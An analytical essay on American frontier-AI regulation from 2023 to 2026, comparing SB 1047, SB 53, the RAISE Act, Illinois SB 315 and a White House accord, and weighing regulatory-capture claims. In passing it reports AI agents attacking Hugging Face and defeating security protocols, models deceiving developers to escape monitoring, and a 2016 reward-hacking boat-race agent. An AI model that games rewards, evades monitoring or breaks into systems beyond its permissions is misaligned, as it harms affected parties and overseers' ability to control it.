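Open models make the effects of a slowdown harder to judge. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling American models, slower progress in America would also slow them. If they don't, a pause of a few months might let them catch up. Kratsios's accusation of theft against Moonshot, if true, therefore supports Amodei's proposal.

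### The White House defends open weights

On 23 November, Nvidia's board announced that it would reinstate Huang, who had resigned as chief executive after reports about his private life. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, a Reuters report, cites unnamed people who said that Trump and Vice President Vance had intervened with the board, partly because they regarded Huang as the protector of American open-weight models. The White House did not comment on this, but an official said on 24 November that "strong support" for open-weight models was its long-standing policy.

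Under that policy, the administration had already told leading developers over the summer that it would exempt open-weight models from its voluntary safety tests. This seems backwards for safety, because only the developer of a closed model can still correct a problem after release. The best defence of the exemption is NTIA's argument that the government can learn from closed models roughly what to expect from open ones. But that works only while open models lag behind closed ones, and the government's joint test of K3 showed that an open model's weaknesses and safeguards have to be measured separately.

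The exemption helped Nvidia and the other signatories, but the administration had favoured open weights since its 2025 action plan and may not have needed persuading. It mainly supported American models, and in November it was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese ones. Two Republican committee chairs in the House, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, and to give American developers of open models more computing power. Their ban would be narrower than the one start-ups had feared in July. But many large technology companies are federal contractors, and if the rule covered their whole business, they might have to stop offering Chinese models to anyone.

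## How the rules changed between 2023 and 2026

By the end of 2026, no American company needed a licence to train or release an AI model, although Altman had proposed one to the Senate in 2023. The largest developers did have new legal duties under California's SB 53, which had applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect in January 2027. The table compares these laws with the vetoed SB 1047, the FRONTIER Act that Congress was considering, and an accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.

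| Instrument | Who is covered | Main duties before release | Penalties and liability | Enforcer | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety protocol, ability to shut down, tests, safeguards, no release if the risk is unreasonable | Up to 10% of training cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat; also damages and injunctions | Attorney general | Legal, but the duty of care extended to modified copies |
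| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, report on each model | Up to $1 million per violation, no new liability for harm | Attorney general | Legal, with no rule on copies that other people modify |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed (June 2025) | Developers that spent over $100 million training models above 10^26 operations | Safety protocol, no release if the risk is unreasonable | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Attorney general | Same duties as closed models |
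| RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general, with a new state oversight office | Much as in SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | Much as in SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced (July 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Risk report; larger developers also need a framework and audits, and the largest need continuous verification | Up to $10 million a day, prison for wilfully violating an emergency order | Commerce Department | Legal, but emergency orders can restrict the developer |
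| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | None | Nobody | No separate rule |

### From forbidding releases to publishing plans

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law, but the two bills also work differently. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they manage the risk of catastrophe and to do what they said, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden unreasonably risky releases.

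According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also earned more than $500 million in the previous year. A large frontier developer has to:

- Publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies dangerous abilities, reduces the risks, uses outside testers and protects unreleased weights.
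- Publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
- Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- Give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report dangers within the company.

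Frontier developers with less revenue must also report incidents, but their reports on new models need only include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. No frontier developer may punish employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks for warning the authorities about a serious danger.

The duty to follow the framework is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. The attorney general can seek a penalty as soon as a company breaks its own rules, whereas SB 1047 allowed penalties only after harm or an imminent threat. But each company writes its own framework, so it can make compliance easy by promising very little. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

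The penalties are also much smaller. For a model that cost $200 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeated one. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that has to pay it. Its penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one with $400 million in revenue faces no penalty under this clause if it fails to report incidents, even though the law requires it to.

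Most of what SB 53 requires was already common practice among the leading companies. Several of them had promised in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a set of voluntary commitments from July 2023, to test major new models for biological, cyber and self-copying abilities, with help from independent experts. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had since adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but found their reporting inconsistent. Anthropic argued in its letter supporting the bill that, without a law, competition might tempt laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. That risk is a good reason to make voluntary practices compulsory, though SB 53 still allows a company to cut back if it says so publicly.

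Many of SB 1047's other duties disappeared:

- the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and the duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm
- the duty to be able to shut a model down
- yearly outside audits and signed statements of compliance
- cloud companies' duty to identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model
- the state's power to change the compute threshold without new legislation

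The legislature kept whistleblower protection, incident reports, published safety plans and a proposal for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Companies that publish weights benefited most from the cuts, because their strongest objection to SB 1047 had been its duty of care, which extended to modified copies. Under SB 53, publishing the weights counts as releasing the model, so Meta would have to publish a report alongside the weights of a large enough Llama model. It could release the model regardless of the report's findings. A start-up that spent $2 million fine-tuning that model would have no duties under the law, because it would not itself have used 10^26 operations.

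### What the working group contributed

Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto. They published their final report on 17 June 2025. Wiener then expanded SB 53, which he had introduced in January, into a broader transparency bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) says the law adopts key elements of the report, and the legislature praised the group by name in its findings.

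The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes the group's passages that led to several provisions of SB 53. The group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about lung cancer, and recommended that developers disclose their risks and how they address them. SB 53 does this through the framework and the reports on new models. The group also suggested compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and SB 53 provides for both. It noted that a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law, so employees who expose this may have no legal protection. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer is creating a serious danger, even if the employer has done nothing illegal.

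The group also recommended judging models by their marginal risk compared with older technology. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. SB 1047 already had a similar exclusion, so this one cannot be entirely the group's work. A developer cannot use SB 53's exclusion to excuse its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same dangerous answer.

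The legislature ignored the report's advice on other points. The group warned against thresholds based on company size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build powerful models, but SB 53 reserves its main duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. The group wanted the state to be able to update its thresholds and even change what they measure. SB 53 only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. The group stressed independent evaluation, and the bill at first required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September. The report therefore explains SB 53's general design much better than its weakness.

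### New York moves closer to California

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The California Assembly committee compared it with SB 53 while Governor Hochul was still considering it. RAISE gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gave them 15 days. The maximum penalty under RAISE was 10 times higher for a first violation and 30 times higher for a repeated one. The committee also says that RAISE protects whistleblowers, but it cites an early version of the bill, and the legislature had probably dropped this protection before the final vote.

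Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, reduced the penalties and replaced most of the text with language close to SB 53's, but kept the 72-hour deadline. They weakened RAISE but also let a company write one framework for both states. Two of the largest states now had nearly the same rules, which weakened the argument that frontier developers faced a patchwork of conflicting laws.

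### Outside audits return

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in late May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), a software company's article, reports votes of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

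The main addition in Illinois SB 315 is a yearly independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports will be required from 1 January 2028 for developers with over $500 million in revenue. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. That is accurate, but the verification is limited. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a check on the developer's compliance. An auditor can therefore find that a company skipped a test it had promised to carry out, but may have nothing to report if the company never promised the test.

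Lawyers disagree about how to describe the three state laws. Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden say Illinois has added to an emerging patchwork. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". The second description is more accurate for frontier safety, because the laws share their main definitions and apply to the same few companies. An auditor can hardly examine OpenAI's safety practices for Illinois alone, so the audit requirement will probably affect how the company works everywhere.

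On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who checks whether an AI system's controls comply with state law to register with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, take jobs in which they have a conflicting financial interest, or assign someone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company within the past year. SB 813 lets auditors apply for official status as an "independent verification organization". If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit by one of these organizations is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. It is unclear how much this protects developers, but it may persuade some to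 pay for an audit.

Nine days later, Newsom ordered the state to speed up both laws. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that officials and experts had until 16 November to advise him on stronger measures, including independent monitors inside laboratories, outside verification of safety frameworks, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. The kill switch resembled the shutdown duty in the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

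The White House accord followed on 29 September. It commits Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to the four layers of control in the table. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. The companies promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is plainly a response to the summer's incidents. They also say it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

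The accord is weaker than the Illinois law, although both provide for outside auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The auditor has to judge whether the company's controls work as intended, and could therefore approve controls that were designed to do little. The accord's four commitments don't include publishing the findings. In the 2023 commitments, companies had promised to have independent experts help test their models, which in some ways is more useful than checking a company's procedures. The accord does add a committee of independent directors. Its signatories include Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had often argued for fewer restrictions.

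### Tracing the amendments

In September 2025, the Assembly committee listed changes that legislators had made to SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". The legislators had removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed protection for contractors who report dangers, and made assessments of internal risks confidential. The list is strong evidence that opponents changed the bill, though a record of their requests followed by matching amendments would be stronger.

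The committee does not say who asked for each change, and some changes went against what the opponents said they wanted. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for recent amendments. But the amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and the three groups objected to that threshold because it excluded small developers with dangerous models. Somebody else must have wanted it raised, possibly smaller AI companies or the governor's office. The groups also failed to get a 60-day period in which companies could correct violations without penalty, more flexible deadlines, or the removal of the special rules for whistleblowers.

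One of the concessions mattered within a year. Legislators had narrowed some kinds of "critical safety incident" to events that caused harm, so a developer that loses control of a model has to report this as a loss of control only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 53 also covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it had no duty to report one of the most serious incidents so far. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that Newsom asked his experts to consider adding such incidents to the definition.

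Wiener did not revive SB 1047's release ban in SB 53, so opponents never had to ask him to remove it. They influenced the new bill through Newsom's veto of SB 1047, to which they had probably contributed decisively. Wiener knew what Newsom had rejected and had to write a bill the governor would sign.

In New York, the investors' super PAC, Leading the Future, supported the law after Hochul weakened it. Its support is good evidence that the amendments suited the opposition, but weaker evidence that the opposition caused them. It was also sensible for Hochul to copy a law that companies already had to follow, and about a week before she signed, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

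### Other explanations

Newsom's politics explain part of what happened in California. In his veto message he had promised to return to the subject, and when he signed SB 53 he presented it as a blueprint for other states while the country lacked a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. By September 2026 he was attacking Washington's "abject failure" to oversee AI. A Democratic governor with national ambitions had an obvious reason to take these positions under a Republican president. But his politics don't explain why New York's governor also removed a release ban and reduced the penalties, or why Illinois legislators added audits. The industry opposed regulation in all three states, so its opposition explains the similarities better than one governor's ambitions do.

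The 2024 election led to the end of the federal duty to report on large models, and the lack of federal rules then gave states a reason to write their own. This helps explain why the states passed these laws, but not why Democratic legislators weakened them.

Competition with China explains even less about the state laws. It strongly influenced the federal government's support for open weights, but the trade groups cited DeepSeek in their letter to Wiener as a reason to cover more developers. Illinois added audits in 2026, when Chinese models were serious competitors. If fear of China had been the main reason for the weaker rules of 2025, stricter ones would have been unlikely a year later.

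Some supporters of safety regulation had doubts about SB 1047. In its 2025 letter, Anthropic preferred disclosure to the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". Its support for disclosure probably made it easier for Wiener to drop the detailed duties. It does not explain why he also dropped liability, because in 2024 Anthropic had wanted penalties after a catastrophe and less interference beforehand, nearly the opposite of SB 53. The California Legislature lists Encode and Economic Security California Action among the sponsors of SB 53. Both had also sponsored SB 1047, so they probably accepted a weaker bill because it could pass rather than because they had changed their minds.

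As far as polls can show, the public favoured safety testing throughout these years. Opinion changed little between 2024 and 2025, so it cannot explain why the rules became weaker, but it may explain why so few legislators voted against them. California's Senate approved SB 53 by 37–0, and in 2026, when AI had become more unpopular, no member of the Illinois House voted against compulsory audits.

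The incidents of summer 2026 seem to explain the later measures, but not the Illinois law, which Pritzker signed five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom cited AI agents that had defeated security protocols and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. The companies had also become more divided. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 as a source of further fragmentation, while OpenAI supported both and asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements. OpenAI's support was a small concession, since neither law forces it to hire an auditor, but it was a change from 2024, when the company opposed SB 1047.

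The campaign was therefore probably the main reason that California had no ban on risky releases and no special liability for catastrophes in 2026. It delayed outside audits more than it prevented them. SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, and Illinois will require them from 2028. Assuming SB 1047's schedule would have survived any court challenge, the delay is about two years. That could matter a great deal, because developers may release several generations of models in that time.

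### A truce

For Fligstein and McAdam, a settlement requires agreement on both rules and positions. There was some agreement by late 2026. Three states had adopted nearly the same rules, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had defined catastrophic risk much as SB 53 did, and hardly anyone still argued that the largest developers should keep their safety plans secret. Six companies that had disagreed about almost everything else had promised to let outsiders check their controls.

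They had not agreed on who should make the rules or whether anyone should be able to stop a release, arguments the industry had seemed to win in 2024. The administration still wanted federal law to replace state laws, while Lori Trahan wanted stronger state laws to survive. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act would allow a release to be stopped, as the release ban in SB 1047 would have done, but no state law in the table does. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked the incoming Congress to create a power to halt dangerous models and new liability rules.

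The result can be described as a truce. Both sides have accepted published safety plans and incident reports for now, but each is still trying to change the other rules. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats 56 seats in the new Senate, too few to pass most bills alone, and Trump can veto whatever they pass. The companies also need Democratic votes to get preemption of state laws through that Congress. Neither side can therefore impose its preferred rules nationally, but Newsom's experts were already considering stricter rules for California.

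## Was the campaign a defence by incumbents?

Whether the campaign against safety regulation was a defence by incumbents depends on who had influence over the rules when the fight began, and on what the campaigners did with it. The claim has four premises:

1. AI is a field in Fligstein and McAdam's sense, with rules that its members broadly understand.
2. The people who ran the campaign had disproportionate influence over those rules.
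3. Safety advocates threatened the rules.
4. The campaign tried to preserve them.

All four have to be true of the same field at the same time, and mixing fields can easily make the claim look stronger than it is. Meta dominated social media advertising, safety advocates threatened the free release of models, and Andreessen Horowitz had friends in the White House from 2025, but these facts concern three different fields. Machine learning research, the market for frontier models and AI policymaking had different rules and leaders, so each needs its own test.

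### Machine learning research

Research was the most settled of these fields in 2023. Researchers earned reputations by publishing their methods, and often their code, for others to check and build on. All four premises are true of Yann LeCun. He was an incumbent who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and had founded Meta's AI research laboratory. When proposals to restrict the release of models threatened the convention of openness, he defended it.

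The charge of defending incumbents is less true of the campaign as a whole. Andreessen Horowitz did not develop AI models, and Nvidia mattered to model developers mainly as a supplier of chips. Companies had also begun to abandon openness without pressure from legislators. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing competition as well as safety.

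Hinton and Bengio had as much standing as LeCun, so the safety advocates were not challengers here either. In *Putting Values and Institutions Back into the Theory of Strategic Action Fields*, Goldstone and Useem (2012) object that Fligstein and McAdam reduce too much to a contest between incumbents and challengers, when many struggles over institutions are between elites. The quarrel among these three prize-winners is a good example.

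LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a start-up because he thought language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. He kept his prestige, but in research he was now a challenger to the incumbents.

### The market for frontier models

In spring 2023 this market was just emerging. OpenAI led it, but nobody knew whether developers would make money from selling access, advertising or services, or whether free models would catch up. Meta was a giant in advertising but a challenger in this market. Fligstein and McAdam expect existing organizations to move into new fields from neighbouring ones, and a new field to become more hierarchical if its members start with very unequal resources. Meta's wealth therefore gave it a good chance of becoming an incumbent, though it was not one yet.

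By 2026 it was much clearer which companies led the market. In October 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months (Amodei, 2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*). Two months later Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic was the world's fourth-most valuable private company (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). By August 2026 its annualized revenue was about $65 billion and investors had valued it at $965 billion, according to Kahn (2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

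Market position did not determine which side a company took. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar market positions, but Anthropic became the largest known donor to the campaign for regulation, while OpenAI's president helped to finance the campaign against it.

In this market, the campaign defended the rule that developers could release a model whenever they chose. Everyone benefited from this freedom, and a challenger trying to catch up probably needed it more than the leader did, so defending it was not a sign of incumbency.

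### AI policymaking

The investors most resembled incumbents in their influence on policy, but they gained that influence only after the campaign had begun. In October 2023 Biden based part of his executive order on a compute threshold, and Andreessen and his allies could only write to him afterwards to complain. Safety advocates had better access at the time. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records a complaint by AI ethics researchers that people worried about extinction had got sympathizers into influential positions and shaped how governments framed the problem. The paper adds that some safety researchers dispute the size of this advantage.

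The big technology companies had a more traditional kind of influence, through lobbying. Meta spent about $91 million lobbying the federal government in the first half of the 2020s, compared with $2.6 million for OpenAI and $1.4 million for Anthropic. These figures cover every subject, including privacy and antitrust, so they are better evidence of the companies' access to government than of how much they lobbied on AI.

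After Trump's victory, the investors' allies David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan were writing federal policy in the White House, which made Andreessen Horowitz an incumbent in federal policy. The firm then supported preemption, a large change to the rules that would have taken away powers states were already using.

Fligstein and McAdam expect incumbents to defend the status quo and new ideas to come from challengers or invaders. Goldstone and Useem call that proposition "plainly false" and argue that elites often start change themselves when they see a threat or an opportunity, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in the Soviet Union. The investors fit Fligstein and McAdam's account poorly, because they resisted new rules when they had little influence over federal AI policy and tried to rewrite old ones when they had a lot. The ten-year moratorium could be seen as a defence of the status quo, since it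 was meant to restore an earlier situation in which nobody regulated AI development. The later preemption proposals do not fit that description, because they called for a federal standard with duties of its own.

Other companies' standing in Washington also changed. In 2023 the government tightened its controls on chip exports at Nvidia's expense, but in 2026 the president and vice president reportedly intervened to bring back Nvidia's chief executive. Anthropic lost standing in Washington. In June 2026 the government issued what Anthropic called an export control directive suspending access to its newest models, though the company still had influence in California.

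The table classifies seven participants by their influence over each field's rules. These are judgements, and several are close.

| Participant | Research | Market for frontier models | Policymaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Outside the field in both years | Investor in leaders and challengers in both years | 2023: challenger. 2026: incumbent in the White House, weaker in Congress and the states |
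| Meta | Incumbent in both years, but less open by 2026 | Challenger in both years | Incumbent on technology policy generally, with less control over AI rules |
| Nvidia | Supplier with growing influence | Dominant supplier in both years | 2023: weak on chip exports. 2026: incumbent |
| Yann LeCun | 2023: incumbent. 2026: eminent, but a challenger on methods | 2023: employed by a challenger. 2026: founder of a challenger | Prominent critic with little control in both years |
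| Hugging Face | Influential host of open models in both years | Challenger to closed developers in both years | Challenger in both years |
| OpenAI | Incumbent in both years | 2023: leader of an unsettled market. 2026: incumbent | Influential in both years |
| Anthropic | 2023: challenger. 2026: incumbent | 2023: challenger. 2026: incumbent | 2023: some influence. 2026: challenger in the White House, influential in California |

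No participant was an incumbent in all three fields in 2023, and the firm that did the most to organize the campaign was not clearly an incumbent in any of them.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI's treatment of its critics in 2025 looks more like the conduct of an incumbent. In August a sheriff's deputy went to Nathan Calvin's home and served him with a subpoena from the company. Calvin had worked on SB 1047 and was by then general counsel of Encode, a three-person advocacy group sponsoring SB 53. He described this publicly on 10 October, after Newsom had signed SB 53. OpenAI had also subpoenaed several other non-profits that criticized it, including the Midas Project, a small watchdog.

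OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to block its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups. That was a reasonable question in the lawsuit, although Encode denied taking Musk's money. Kwon's explanation does not account for OpenAI's demand for Encode's communications about SB 53, which had no obvious bearing on the case. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote that this "doesn't seem great".

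A subpoena costs a company of OpenAI's size almost nothing, but answering one can occupy three people for weeks. The episode shows that OpenAI could burden critics who could not do the same to it. The episode is weaker evidence about the campaign as a whole, because the investors had no known part in the subpoenas and OpenAI may have been concerned mainly with Musk, who owned a rival company.

### The case for the start-ups

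On the opposite reading, start-ups and open developers were resisting rules that would have entrenched the largest laboratories. Fligstein and McAdam's own theory supports this reading. They expect licences and other official recognition to strengthen whoever is already ahead. In May 2023 the head of the leading developer asked the Senate for a licensing agency, which a founder could sincerely have seen as a threat.

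Compliance also has fixed costs. If lawyers, tests and paperwork cost $2 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends 10% of it on compliance, while a company with $20 billion spends 0.01%. The larger company can also afford to help write the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three features that make an industry prone to regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to serve themselves. AI has all three: the technology changes quickly, the companies know far more than the officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Legislators who recognize that they don't understand the technology turn to experts, many of whom work for the companies the legislators want to regulate.

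Warnings about extinction can help the companies that issue them. Bristow and colleagues point out that such warnings make the companies' products sound powerful, attract staff and investors, and draw attention away from complaints about copyright or surveillance. The warnings may also lead to burdensome rules that only large companies can manage.

The argument is strongest for open weights. If the law had made it too risky to publish the best models, thousands of small companies would have had to buy from a few suppliers, some of which were also their competitors. The start-ups would have been right to fear this even if everyone who proposed the restriction was sincere.

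Goldstone and Useem give a reason to doubt that regulation must end in capture. They argue that in democratic institutions, the bodies that enforce the rules exist to protect weaker members from stronger ones, and that the main struggle is over who controls those bodies. If they are right, good design can reduce the danger of capture, for instance by exempting small companies.

This reading also fits the small companies better than it fits the campaign's funders. Andreessen Horowitz owned part of OpenAI, and Meta was one of the richest companies in the world.

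### Sacks against Clark

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture came from the White House. On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who ran its policy work, published a speech called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Clark (2025) compares humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds that the creatures are real. He argues that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, do not fully understand the results, and are beginning to use them to build their successors.

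Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also claimed that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Not all investors sided with Sacks. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

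The speech itself is poor evidence for the charge. Clark wants companies to listen to labour groups, religious leaders and the public, and he wants the public to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He does not ask for licences or limits on open models. He argues for having a system of disclosure in place before a public crisis comes. A suspicious reader could cite his remark, made as part of that argument, that such a crisis gives policymakers "air cover" for more ambitious measures.

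His fear also seems to be older than his financial interest in it. Clark recalls a post that he and Amodei published in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit with little to sell. They had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and instead of finishing the race it kept circling the same targets, crashing into walls and catching fire. Clark thinks language models present the same problem, because developers still reward something that only approximates what they want. This is good evidence that he means what he says, though he could be sincere and still support a rule that helps his employer.

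### Testing the capture charge

Anthropic had nothing to do with most of the roughly 1,100 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, so Sacks's claim about the states is easy to reject.

The claim that regulation hurts start-ups does not hold for SB 53, whose main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Amodei says that Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption. If so, the company did influence the law, but in a way that spared its smaller competitors. Developers below the revenue threshold have only light duties, and only if they train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The cost of computing power keeps far more companies out of this market than SB 53 does. If a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million, compliance costs of $2 million would add 2%.

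Amodei is less convincing when he argues that Anthropic would never harm start-ups because tens of thousands of them are its customers. A company can want its customers to prosper and still prefer that they have no other supplier. The start-ups most at risk from strict rules are those that publish models or compete with Anthropic.

For the same reason, Anthropic's proposals of July 2026 are better evidence for Sacks's accusation than the speech he attacked. The compulsory tests that Amodei wanted would be harder on open developers than on closed ones. The exemption for start-ups and universities, as Quartz (2026) describes it, covers only their less capable models, so a small company with a very capable open model would not qualify, however low its revenue. Amodei also called for action against distillation, a month after Anthropic had accused the Chinese firm Alibaba of distilling its models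 on a large scale.

Sacks and Amodei argued about this again in August 2026, after Sacks had left government. Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller ones. In the exchange that followed, Sacks wrote that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that models would wait in line while China moved ahead. Kahn, who took Amodei's side, noted that San Francisco has over 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison doesn't help much, because a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier laboratory and doesn't need an inspector's approval for every new dish. Sacks had a point about delay, which can hurt a challenger more than fees do, but his objection applies to approval before release, which neither SB 53 nor the speech had proposed.

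The strongest evidence against the capture theory is that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. If strict rules protect the largest developers, these companies either misjudged their interests or did not expect this bill to protect them. A defender of the theory could plausibly answer that the federal licence Altman proposed in 2023 would have kept rivals out, whereas SB 1047 mostly added liability. The companies' opposition is therefore better evidence against the theory for SB 1047 than for Altman's proposal. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, concedes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. It adds that large firms have often used existing rules to their advantage.

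### Capture by weak rules

Companies can also capture policy by keeping it weak, though most people who warn of capture have strict rules in mind. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most interviewees worried that industry would obtain weak regulation or none. They mentioned a broad open-source exemption and higher compute thresholds, both of which opponents of regulation wanted, as ways of weakening the EU's AI Act.

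The interviewees thought companies tried to influence policy mainly by setting the agenda (a theme in 15 interviews) and by direct advocacy (13), while influence over academic research came up in ten interviews. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American policy. The study is small, the interviews took place before the main fight over SB 1047, and nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI took part. It also does not cover later events in Washington, where an investor with holdings in the industry went on to direct AI policy.

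Wei and colleagues question whether some people who accused others of regulatory capture in 2023 were sincere, because the accusation served their own interests. These people include Andreessen, LeCun and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. The accusation did serve their interests, but most positions in this dispute also served the people who held them, and the accusation could still be true.

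Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, read 100 news articles and identified 249 instances of 27 mechanisms that can lead to regulatory capture. The most common justification for them was that regulation stifles innovation. This was the campaign's main argument, so on this evidence the charge fits Sacks's allies better than Anthropic. But Birhane and colleagues group Anthropic with OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia as "Big AI", which hides the disagreements among these companies. They also say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and 75 of the articles came from one news agency.

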